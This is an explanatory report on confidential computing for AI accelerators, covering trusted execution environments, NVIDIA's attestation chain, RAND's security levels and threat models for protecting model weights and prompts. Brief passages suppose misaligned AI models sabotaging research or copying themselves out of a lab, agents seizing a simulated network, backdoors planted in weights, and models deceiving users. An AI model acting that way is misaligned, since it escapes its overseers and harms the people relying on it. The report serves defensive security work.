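# Security and confidentiality practices for AI processors and their relevance to AI safety

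## What AI accelerators hold, and how a processor can keep it secret

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). While it runs, an accelerator holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. It also holds users' inputs and the model's outputs. Confidential computing refers to techniques that keep such material secret even from the people who operate the machine. Chip makers first developed it for ordinary processors in cloud data centres, and NVIDIA has extended it to GPUs since 2023.

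Demand for this protection comes from mistrust among the parties involved. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes their concerns. The owner of a proprietary model cannot be sure that the company running the servers will leave the weights alone. The people whose data goes into the model worry that the server company or the model's owner will misuse it. The server company does not know whether its customers' software is harmless.

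### One request through a server

A chatbot might run on a rented server with a central processor (CPU), a disk and eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested such a server for Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. One of the models they ran has 229 billion parameters. At roughly four bits each, its weights take up about 115 gigabytes and would fit on a cheap portable drive.

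The weights are stored on disk, where the operator can keep them encrypted. To start the service, software on the CPU obtains the key, decrypts the weights and writes them into the CPU's memory. They then cross the PCIe link, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, into the GPU's memory. They stay there for as long as the service runs, which may be weeks.

A user's prompt then arrives over the internet under TLS, the encryption that web browsers use. The server software decrypts it in CPU memory, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and copies them to the GPU over PCIe. The GPU processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, the model's working memory of the conversation. It then produces the answer one token at a time, using the weights and the KV cache for each one, and returns each token to the CPU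 over PCIe. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they also exchange partial results over fast direct links, which NVIDIA calls NVLink. Finally, the server software turns the tokens into text, encrypts it and sends it back to the user.

On an ordinary server, encryption covers only the two ends of this path. Asad and Grunseid note that prompt, answer, KV cache and weights all lie in plaintext in the host's memory and on the links, where the host's operating system, another customer with enough privileges, or someone with physical access to the machine can reach them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study that reconstructed how NVIDIA's protections work, observes that administrators of an ordinary host can also freely read and change GPU memory over PCIe. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur,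 2025) notes that PCIe analysers, which sit between host and card and record all traffic, are common debugging tools. Gu and colleagues cite researchers who have reconstructed neural networks by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic.

### Why data in use needs hardware

Engineers distinguish data at rest (in storage), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in the middle of a computation). Disk encryption protects data at rest, and TLS protects data in transit. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor's arithmetic circuits work on unencrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted data, but the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that defines the field's terms, rates it low on speed and on the amount of data it can handle in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The Consortium adds that homomorphic encryption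 by itself cannot ensure that the machine performed the correct operations. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, something on the machine has to decrypt the weights, so their secrecy depends on who else can access them there.

Software cannot protect data by itself, because whoever controls one layer of a computer's software can usually get round the protections in the layers above. Near the bottom of a cloud server is the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. If a cloud company rents half a server to a hospital and half to a bank, the hypervisor keeps the two apart, and traditionally it can read the memory of both. Below the hypervisor are little more than the chip and its firmware. Keeping the keys and access rules there still requires the customer to trust the chip's maker, but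 the Confidential Computing Consortium argues that it removes the need to trust the makers of the host's operating system and drivers, or the cloud company and its administrators.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. The Consortium's definition requires "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view the data in use, change it, or change the code that works on it. For example, a hospital could run a diagnostic model over patient records inside a TEE on a rented server, and an administrator who dumped the server's memory would find only ciphertext. Protecting the code matters as much as protecting the data, because the hospital would have no reason to believe a diagnosis if outsiders could change the code that produced it.

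A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that encloses an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. A firm can move an existing web server into one without recompiling it.

These protections are of little use to a remote customer who cannot tell whether the cloud company has switched them on. Proof has to start from a root of trust, the fixed hardware and secret key on which all later checks of a chip depend. In Blackwell GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this key is a private signing key that is fused into the silicon at the factory and never exposed to software, firmware or the host. The chip also records measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of firmware, software or settings taken as they load. If someone alters a single byte of the firmware, its hash no longer matches the value that the manufacturer published.

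Attestation combines these in a signed report of the chip's identity and measurements, which a remote party can check. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer's service that sends a machine-learning model to a customer's device only after examining the device's evidence. If the device already stores the model in encrypted form, the service sends the key instead. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the device, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. A valid report establishes which software loaded, but the person reading it still has to decide whether to trust that software.

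### Protecting a whole virtual machine

Two designs for confidential virtual machines dominate on server CPUs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's design, compares the cloud customer to a tenant who expects the landlord not to install cameras in the bedroom. AMD's processor gives each virtual machine a random encryption key when the virtual machine boots. Engines in the memory controllers encrypt everything on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back, and the hypervisor never obtains the key.

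Encryption alone doesn't stop a hostile hypervisor from tampering with memory it can't read. The hypervisor could still overwrite a page with garbage, or restore an old copy of the ciphertext so that the virtual machine works with stale data. AMD addresses this with a table that has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page, recording which virtual machine owns the page and at which address it belongs. On a server with a terabyte of memory, the table takes up about four gigabytes. The processor checks the table when software or a device tries to reach a page, and blocks writes from anyone but the owner. According to the article, these protections reduce performance by about 4% on a general processor benchmark and 2% on a server-side Java benchmark.

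Intel calls its confidential virtual machines trust domains. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes a special software module that runs in a processor mode of its own, inside a reserved range of memory, and manages the separation between host and guest. The processor encrypts each domain's memory under a dedicated key and also isolates the contents of its registers. Even the most privileged software outside the domain, Intel states, can neither inspect nor modify its memory or processor state. (Intel's older SGX protects a single application and requires special programming.)

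In both designs, the hypervisor still schedules virtual machines, allocates their memory, and can shut any of them down.

### Why the GPU lay outside the boundary

In the first versions of SEV-SNP and TDX, the trust boundary included only the CPU and the virtual machine's private memory. Disks, network cards, GPUs and anything else plugged into the server were outside it. These devices read and write memory directly, without going through the CPU, and the designers treated them all as possibly hostile. To save a file, a confidential virtual machine therefore encrypts it in software and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, a shared area of memory that the disk can read.

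That works for a disk, which only stores data, but a GPU has to compute with what it receives. For Gu and colleagues, the central difficulty is that code and data must end up as plaintext in the GPU's memory, and must get there over a link that an attacker can tap. With an ordinary GPU, a confidential virtual machine had to send the weights and prompts unencrypted to a device that the host could read at will, so its protection did not cover the GPU, where most of the AI work happens.

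Academic groups had proposed remedies. Graviton (2018) modified the GPU's command processor but could be tested only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. HIX (2019) changed the interconnect but did not protect against physical attacks on PCIe and GPU memory. NVIDIA changed the silicon itself in its Hopper generation, whose H100 was the first commercial GPU with such protection. Early access began in July 2023, and general release followed in February 2024. In confidential mode, the GPU joins a confidential virtual machine's protected domain. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation, the two agree on session keys, and a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from accessing the protected part of the GPU's memory. This mode also requires a CPU with TDX or AMD's SEV.

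| Place on the path | What lies there | Ordinary server | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Weights | Ciphertext, if the operator encrypts | Ciphertext; key released only after attestation |
| CPU memory | Weights during loading, prompts, answers | Plaintext, open to the host | Encrypted under the virtual machine's own key |
| PCIe link | Everything on its way to or from the GPU | Plaintext | Encrypted |
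| GPU memory | Weights, KV cache | Plaintext, open to the host | Plaintext behind a firewall (Hopper) |
| Links between GPUs | Partial results | Plaintext | Plaintext on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell |

The sources for the GPU memory entry conflict. Asad and Grunseid write that on Blackwell the data remain encrypted in GPU memory too. But their own list of what the system encrypts includes only PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink, and their study measured speed and assumed the security worked. Gu and colleagues examined the H100's security mechanisms directly, so their account is more reliable, at least for Hopper. They report that the weights and the KV cache are unencrypted in GPU memory, and are protected by the firewall and by the difficulty of probing memory sealed into the same package as the processor.

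The protected domain has since grown. Blackwell allows up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine with NVLink encryption, and NVIDIA now advertises a single domain across the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs of a rack in its Rubin generation. Support is less consistent across the industry. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1 written some time after November 2025, reported that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. A set of weights is only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds a copy, and the post gives the example of Anthropic, which runs its models on Google, Amazon and NVIDIA chips.

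### Four purposes for AI safety

Chip makers market these features mainly to businesses with confidential data and to companies that sell models. People concerned with AI safety have other uses for them.

One safety reason to protect a model's weights is that a thief could strip out their safeguards. A developer who serves a model over the internet can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off a dangerous user, but none of these controls apply to someone running a stolen copy. The thief can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copy. Confidential computing reduces the number of people who could steal the weights, because only a machine that has passed attestation receives the key. It does not protect against flaws in the serving software, which runs inside the protected boundary, and NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its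 design does not cover.

They also want models that nobody can secretly alter. Someone able to write to the weights could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase, and the operator might never notice. If the measurements include the weights, a developer can confirm that the running model is the one it tested. But this check only detects changes made after the developer recorded the hash of the weights, so it will miss a backdoor introduced during training.

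Keeping use private while still checking it for misuse is harder. Hiding prompts from the operator protects a patient's questions, but it also protects someone planning an attack. One solution is to run the misuse detector inside the TEE with the model, and to use attestation to show users exactly which detector runs and what it may report. Users and the operator must then both accept the detector's rules, and the operator sees only what those rules allow.

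The remaining aim is to let outsiders verify claims about models and chips. A company might tell a regulator that it serves only the version that passed a safety evaluation, or a government might promise that certain chips are not training a model beyond an agreed size. A report signed with a key that the claimant cannot extract is better evidence than the claimant's word. But the report covers only one chip and the software measured on it, so verifying a promise about everything a company or country is doing requires much more evidence.

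These protections do not make a model's own goals safe. A TEE stops outsiders from reading or changing a program while it runs, but it does not control what the program does with its permitted inputs and outputs. A model can deceive its users just as well on genuine hardware with correct measurements, and the TEE makes it harder for an operator to inspect the model's working memory.

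## Deciding what to protect, from whom, and for how long

A threat model is a written account of what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and which attacks the defender has decided not to defend against. The same measure can be vital or useless depending on the threat model. Encrypting the PCIe link stops an administrator with a bus analyser from reading the data that crosses it, but it does not stop an engineer who has permission to download the weights.

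Suppose an AI lab rents a cluster from a cloud company and runs its model there for a hospital, which sends it patient records.

### Assets and attackers

The lab cares most about the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives them priority partly because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model. It cites estimates that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years and $78 million. A thief who has the weights avoids all of that and needs only the model's architecture and computers to run it on, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because few people need to copy them and a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture.

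The hospital cares most about its prompts and the model's answers. If it also trains the model further on its own records, the training data become just as sensitive. Both parties want to protect the model's integrity, so that nobody can alter the weights or the software unnoticed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds a lab's research and software to the assets to protect, since a rival could use them to build a comparable model. Chip security does little to protect research ideas, because they are in source code, messages and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away.

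Attackers differ most in the access they start with. An outside criminal starts from the internet. Another cloud tenant has an account on the same hardware, and a cloud administrator controls the host. An insider at the lab has valid credentials. A state may be able to reach the machines physically, or to bribe someone who can. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to military takeover, and stresses that a strong defence against one kind of attack gives no protection against the others. Some attacks need very little money. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

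AI agents also belong on the list of potential attackers. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every run, at a median cost of $168. The model's safeguards were off and no security team was responding, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as acknowledging that a setup error let the model start further inside the network than planned. The test is therefore a weaker guide to break-ins from outside, but it more closely matches the case of an agent that already runs on a cluster.

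### Three parties who distrust one another

In the terms of NVIDIA's account of mutual distrust, the lab is the model owner, the cloud company is the infrastructure provider and the hospital is the data owner. Each is an attacker in another's threat model, and confidential computing helps some of them more than others.

Confidential computing helps the lab most against the cloud company. The weights arrive encrypted, and a key broker, a service outside the cloud company's control, releases the key only after attestation succeeds. The hospital gets similar protection for its records. If the hospital instead runs the lab's model on its own servers, it becomes the infrastructure provider, and the lab has to protect the weights from its customer. NVIDIA designed its architecture largely for this case, because many businesses keep sensitive data outside the public cloud and still want to use proprietary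 models.

The hospital has less protection against the lab. A TEE keeps outsiders away from the model and the patient records, but the lab's serving software runs inside it and reads the records in plaintext. Attestation identifies that software, but somebody still has to check that it doesn't store the records or send them elsewhere.

The cloud company worries about hostile code from its customers. NVIDIA's design runs each workload in its own small virtual machine instead of sharing the host's kernel (the core of the operating system). This makes it harder for a customer's program to break out. But the cloud company can no longer inspect the customer's memory for malware, and has to rely on what it can see from outside, such as network traffic.

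### RAND's five security levels

A lab can't defend equally against everyone, so it needs a way to state how strong an attacker it has prepared for. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, national security agencies and elsewhere, and sorted attacking operations into five classes by resources and skill. The experts helped score how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class. RAND then defined five security levels, each by the class of operation that a system at that level can probably thwart. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

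| Level | Operations it should withstand | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Very few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, advanced red-teaming |
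| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Air-gapped network and weight enclaves (in the 2026 draft standard) |

RAND first lists confidential computing at SL4, with the qualifier "when available". A lab that buys confidential GPUs while its researchers keep copies of the weights on laptops is therefore taking security measures in the wrong order. RAND adds insiders to the threat model only at SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

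The evidence for the upper levels is weaker. The experts largely agreed about what less capable attackers can do but disagreed much more about states, especially over side-channel attacks and stockpiles of unknown software flaws. RAND suspects that its estimates are too low, because most state operations never become public. The levels also sort attackers by skill and resources, but cheap AI agents make skill less dependent on resources. A criminal group that can rent expert hacking for a few hundred dollars may attempt attacks that RAND's experts thought in 2024 only a state could carry out.

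### Work on the highest level since 2024

RAND described SL5 as a goal. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 with members from AI labs, data centres and government, has been turning it into requirements. In the group's first draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues define the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. They wrote the standard for a lab close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it could accept cutting the model off from the internet.

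The draft calls for an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to outside networks. This network contains weight enclaves, each in a single building, which house the systems that read the weights directly. The enclaves run only code that the lab has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails.

The bandwidth limit relies on the size of the weights. The weights of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A thief could send that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second link in about three and a half hours. Over a one-megabit-per-second link it would take 144 days, yet that link could still carry some 30,000 tokens of text per second for legitimate users. Compression would help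 the thief somewhat. The limit also makes it harder for the lab to train one model across several sites, which requires exchanging enormous files. Thiergart and colleagues would have staff carry these files on encrypted drives, but concede that this may rule out such training altogether.

They also find current accelerators inadequate. They want a chip that can block the host from its memory on its own, whereas NVIDIA's Blackwell depends on the CPU's TEE for that. Current chips also don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Chip makers need years to add such features, so the draft concentrates on what a lab must order or build early. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

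Misaligned AI models count as insiders in this threat model because they might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. The draft doesn't yet include measures specific to them, but many of its defences against spies would also work against them. For example, an enclave that runs only signed code and has a slow connection to the outside constrains a model as well as a person.

It is unsettled whether a company can reach SL5 without a government. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting as the best private substitute for security clearances, but leave open whether this would be enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government has the necessary powers, and that companies will underinvest in any case because each extra layer costs more while the benefit to national security goes mostly to others. Researchers behind the original RAND report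 propose a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay for the think tank IFP. The case for government help is strongest on counterintelligence, since no company can investigate a foreign spy network. It is weaker on buildings, because the draft standard adapts the US government's published rules for rooms that hold secret material, and a private firm can hire people to build those.

### What NVIDIA's confidential mode should withstand

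Confidential mode has a much narrower threat model than SL5. Gu and colleagues describe that model, which builds on the one for the CPU protections that confidential mode relies on. The attacker may control the host's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices, and may read the host's memory. On the GPU side, the attacker may record and alter traffic on the link to the CPU, load different firmware onto the card, move the card from one confidential virtual machine to another, or unplug it and plug it back in. A dishonest cloud administrator could do all of this.

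Confidential mode leaves two kinds of attack out of scope. It does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the host can stop the work at any time. This is partly good for AI safety, because an operator can still switch off a model that misbehaves. It also does not guarantee protection against an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but a state with stolen cards to practise on might accept losing some. Intel and AMD also exclude physical attacks from their CPU guarantees.

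The confidential virtual machine is itself a weak point. It holds the weights and prompts before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the card, so anyone who breaks into it defeats the GPU's protection without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which owners have to fix with firmware and microcode updates. An intruder in the virtual machine could also use side channels on the GPU, much as another tenant might on a shared card. Confidential mode offers no defence against an insider who writes the serving software, or an AI agent that runs beside it, because both are already inside the boundary.

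### How long secrecy is worth having

The value of stolen weights falls as free models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same benchmark score as each of the main models with downloadable weights. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, trailed by 64 days when Moonshot published its weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

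Those figures probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Together, the estimates suggest that someone who steals a model on the day of its release gains between two and ten months over people who wait for a free equivalent. Under the one-megabit limit, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would use up nearly five months of that lead.

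Elaborate protection may still be worth the money for the most dangerous models, even if the secret will be worthless within a year. The lag is counted from a model's public release, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The SL5 draft is meant for such unreleased models. A delay also helps defenders. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that UK officials think open-weight models may match the Astra models' hacking abilities in 2027, so keeping today's weights secret gives hospitals and power companies some months to repair their networks. Once a developer publishes a model, RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies.

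A rival can also shorten the delay without stealing anything, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to US security agencies, Chinese companies use distillation against American models. Confidential computing can't prevent this, because paying customers are supposed to receive the outputs. The lab has to look for suspicious patterns of use instead.

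Patient records need protection for much longer than weights. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A spy could record the hospital's traffic today and wait for a quantum computer that can break the method the two ends used to agree on a key. If that takes ten years, any weights in the recording will be obsolete, but the diagnoses may still embarrass or endanger patients. Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such computers, is therefore more urgent for prompts than for weights. US agencies said in December 2026 that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat.

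A chip's cryptography has to last as long as the chip. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature could load false firmware, and the owner may have no way to replace the keys or algorithms built into the silicon. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that, for this reason, the NSA advises operators of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust. A lab that expects to use its accelerators for many years has the same reason to ask about these protections before buying.

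### A worked threat model

For the lab, the cloud company and the hospital, a first version might look like this.

| Asset | Attacker | Measure | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Outside criminal | Few copies, patched serving software, narrow interfaces | Unknown software flaws; distillation through normal use |
| Weights | Cloud administrator | Confidential mode, with key release after attestation | Flaws in the CPU's TEE |
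| Weights | Insider at the lab | Approval by two people, signed code, bandwidth limit | Colleagues who collude; staff who write the trusted code |
| Weights | State with physical access | Guarded buildings, tamper response, staff vetting | Probing inside the chip package; bribery |
| Weights | AI agent on the cluster | Confined environment, minimal permissions, bandwidth limit | Harm the agent can do within its permissions |
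| Prompts and outputs | Cloud administrator | TLS that ends inside the confidential virtual machine, confidential mode | Timing and size of messages; anything the serving software logs |
| Prompts and outputs | Another tenant | A whole GPU for each customer | Side channels in other shared equipment |
| Prompts and outputs | Spy who records traffic for later | Post-quantum key exchange | Traffic recorded before the upgrade |
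| Hospital's training data | The lab | Training inside a TEE, with code the hospital has reviewed | Records that the model memorises and repeats |
| Integrity of the model | Insider or supplier | Measurements that include the weights, screening of training data | Backdoors planted before the lab recorded the hash |
| Availability | Cloud administrator | A second provider and encrypted backups | Interruptions during the switch |

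## Checking a chip before giving it the weights

In the example of the lab, the cloud company and the hospital, the lab's weights are stored encrypted on the cloud company's disk. Before the lab hands over the key, it needs to know that the accelerator is genuine, runs the manufacturer's firmware, and has confidential mode on. The chip itself has to provide the evidence, which depends on how the chip started.

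NVIDIA publishes only an outline of that start-up process. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the rest for the H100. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted messages between the drivers and the GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They couldn't watch the processors inside the GPU directly, so they inferred some of the details.

### Starting the security processors

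The hypervisor turns confidential mode on by changing a setting stored on the card, which takes effect at the next reset. NVIDIA says that during the reset, the GPU blocks all access to its memory until the firmware has wiped it. The hypervisor is untrusted, but it gains nothing by leaving the mode off if the lab checks the setting before releasing the key.

Several small processors inside the GPU then start in turn, and each one's firmware has to pass a signature check before it runs. On some boards the sequence begins with an external root of trust, a controller made by Microchip. It checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the first security processor on the GPU. The FSP's permanent boot code then checks the same firmware again. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources, starts next, followed by SEC2, a security processor that NVIDIA designed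 for confidential mode.

NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, the software through which an operating system controls the GPU. The driver places two pieces of firmware, a first-stage loader and a resource manager, in unencrypted memory that the untrusted host can alter. It tells the FSP where to find the loader and supplies the loader's hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies the loader and then verifies its signature. The loader copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it. Copying before verifying prevents the host from swapping the firmware between the check and the copy.

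A hostile host can use this arrangement to stop the GPU from starting, but it can't run its own firmware without NVIDIA's signing key or a flaw in the checks. The host might still load an old NVIDIA-signed version with a known vulnerability. A signature check accepts any validly signed version, so the lab also needs to check which version is running.

NVIDIA engineers said in a 2023 talk that the FSP sets up confidential mode and handles attestation, but the company's patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved these functions as the design evolved. They consider the difference unimportant for security because customers have to trust both processors anyway.

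### Agreeing on 44 keys

The driver inside the virtual machine sets up a private channel across the exposed PCIe link by opening a session with the GSP. The session uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys.

SPDM relies on a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, the driver picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ, where g is a public value, and the GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends gᵇ. Each side raises the value it received to the power of its own secret number, so both get gᵃᵇ. The exchange uses a kind of arithmetic in which an eavesdropper who has seen gᵃ and gᵇ has no practical way to compute gᵃᵇ. A host could still try to intercept the messages and run a separate exchange with each side, so the GPU also has to prove its identity.

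From the shared secret, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys.

| Part of the GPU | Keys | Traffic they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Management commands, memory transfers and fault reports, with two keys for each |
| SEC2 | 6 | Work submitted by applications, work submitted by the kernel, and commands to wipe memory, with an encryption key and a signing key for each |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data: eight engines, two directions, and separate keys for applications and the kernel |

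The copy engines move most of the weights and prompts. Each engine has its own keys, so a message that an attacker recorded on one engine won't decrypt on another. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so someone who seizes the card afterwards can't use it to decrypt recorded traffic. But a large quantum computer could break ordinary Diffie-Hellman, so recordings of the PCIe link pose the same long-term risk to the hospital's patient records as recordings of internet traffic.

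### What the host can still read

A GPU's control registers hold its settings and status. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change them through a 16-megabyte range of addresses on the PCIe link. Confidential mode turns on a filter, the BAR0 decoupler, that blocks most of this range. A few registers stay open so that the operator can manage the card.

To find out how many, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acted as a hostile host. It read the whole range four bytes at a time, once with confidential mode off and once with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

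| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable fields fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The filter also hides the register layout, because an attacker who reads a zero can't tell whether the register is protected or doesn't exist.

The remaining fields could still be unsafe despite the low percentage, because a single badly chosen register could be enough to leak a secret. NVIDIA has not documented what the 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues call on it to explain them. The scan also tested only whether the host could read fields, and a host that could write to even one important setting might do more damage than one that could read many temperature values.

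### The signed report

Attestation gives the lab evidence of what happened during start-up. It relies on a private identity key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip. NVIDIA says it destroys all other copies during manufacture. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at each full reset by combining the identity key with measurements of its firmware. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. If the measured firmware changes, so does the attestation key.

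A verifier, the program that examines the evidence, needs a chain of five certificates to connect this key to NVIDIA:

- The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key.
- The device identity certificate identifies the individual GPU.
- The provisioner certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the device's identity.
- The model certificate sits between the provisioner and the root.
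- The root certificate is the one that NVIDIA signs for itself, and on which the other four depend.

The GPU supplies the first two, and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root with its own, because a malicious driver could otherwise invent an entire chain ending in a fake root. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. Revocation lets NVIDIA withdraw approval from a chip or a firmware version after it has shipped. If NVIDIA revokes a driver or a card's built-in firmware (the VBIOS), its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* instructs users to switch to another version.

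After verifying the chain, the verifier checks the report itself. For each report, it sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, and the GPU includes the nonce in the report it signs. A host can't reuse a good report from last month, because it would contain the wrong nonce.

The report has 64 records for measurements of firmware and configuration, and it identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS. The verifier downloads two lists of expected values for these versions from NVIDIA, checks the signatures on the lists, and compares the expected values with the report. If everything matches, the software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its ready state and begin running AI programs on it. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same procedure for a single Blackwell GPU.

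The verifier can run inside the customer's virtual machine or as a remote service operated by NVIDIA. Both normally contact NVIDIA for revocation data and expected values, so neither suits the air-gapped networks that the draft SL5 standard requires. In its early H100 white paper, NVIDIA promised a local option for such networks but warned that the revocation data there could become outdated. An air-gapped lab would have to carry in fresh data regularly, and until the next delivery it might accept a chip that NVIDIA had already revoked.

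### Releasing the key or withholding it

The lab can use these reports to decide who receives the key to its weights. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. The confidential virtual machine boots on the cloud company's server, and the CPU records measurements of its firmware and boot software.
2. The lab's key broker sends the virtual machine a nonce.
3. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys. It returns one report from the CPU and another from the GPU, both tied to the nonce, with the new public key tied to the CPU's report.
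4. The broker checks both reports against the lab's policy.
5. If they pass, the broker encrypts the weight key with the new public key and sends it. The host can carry this message but cannot open it.

In the bug report *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, lripoll96 describes an H100 that failed attestation because a single measurement was wrong. lripoll96 had rented the GPU from Google Cloud with Intel's TDX. It passed attestation after a fresh start on 1 March 2026 and failed after an automatic reboot the next day. The table shows how the lab's broker would handle each result, with only the first four bytes of each 48-byte measurement.

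| | 1 March, fresh start | 2 March, after reboot |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates, signature and nonce | Valid | Valid |
| Expected value of record 9 | 4b3ed0f8 | 4b3ed0f8 |
| Value from the GPU | 4b3ed0f8 | c80a9b62 |
| Overall result | Pass | Fail |
| What the lab's broker does | Sends the key | Withholds the key |

On 2 March the GPU was still genuine and its signature was valid, but it failed the check because one of 64 records didn't match. The broker can't tell how serious the difference is, because changing one bit of the firmware changes the entire hash.

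The cause was apparently a fault rather than an attack. lripoll96 had seen the same wrong value in February, and only a full stop and restart of the virtual machine cleared it. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the mismatch as a known issue, and Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. In another case, NVIDIA had repaired some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repair changed the chips' measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 treated the new values as wrong.

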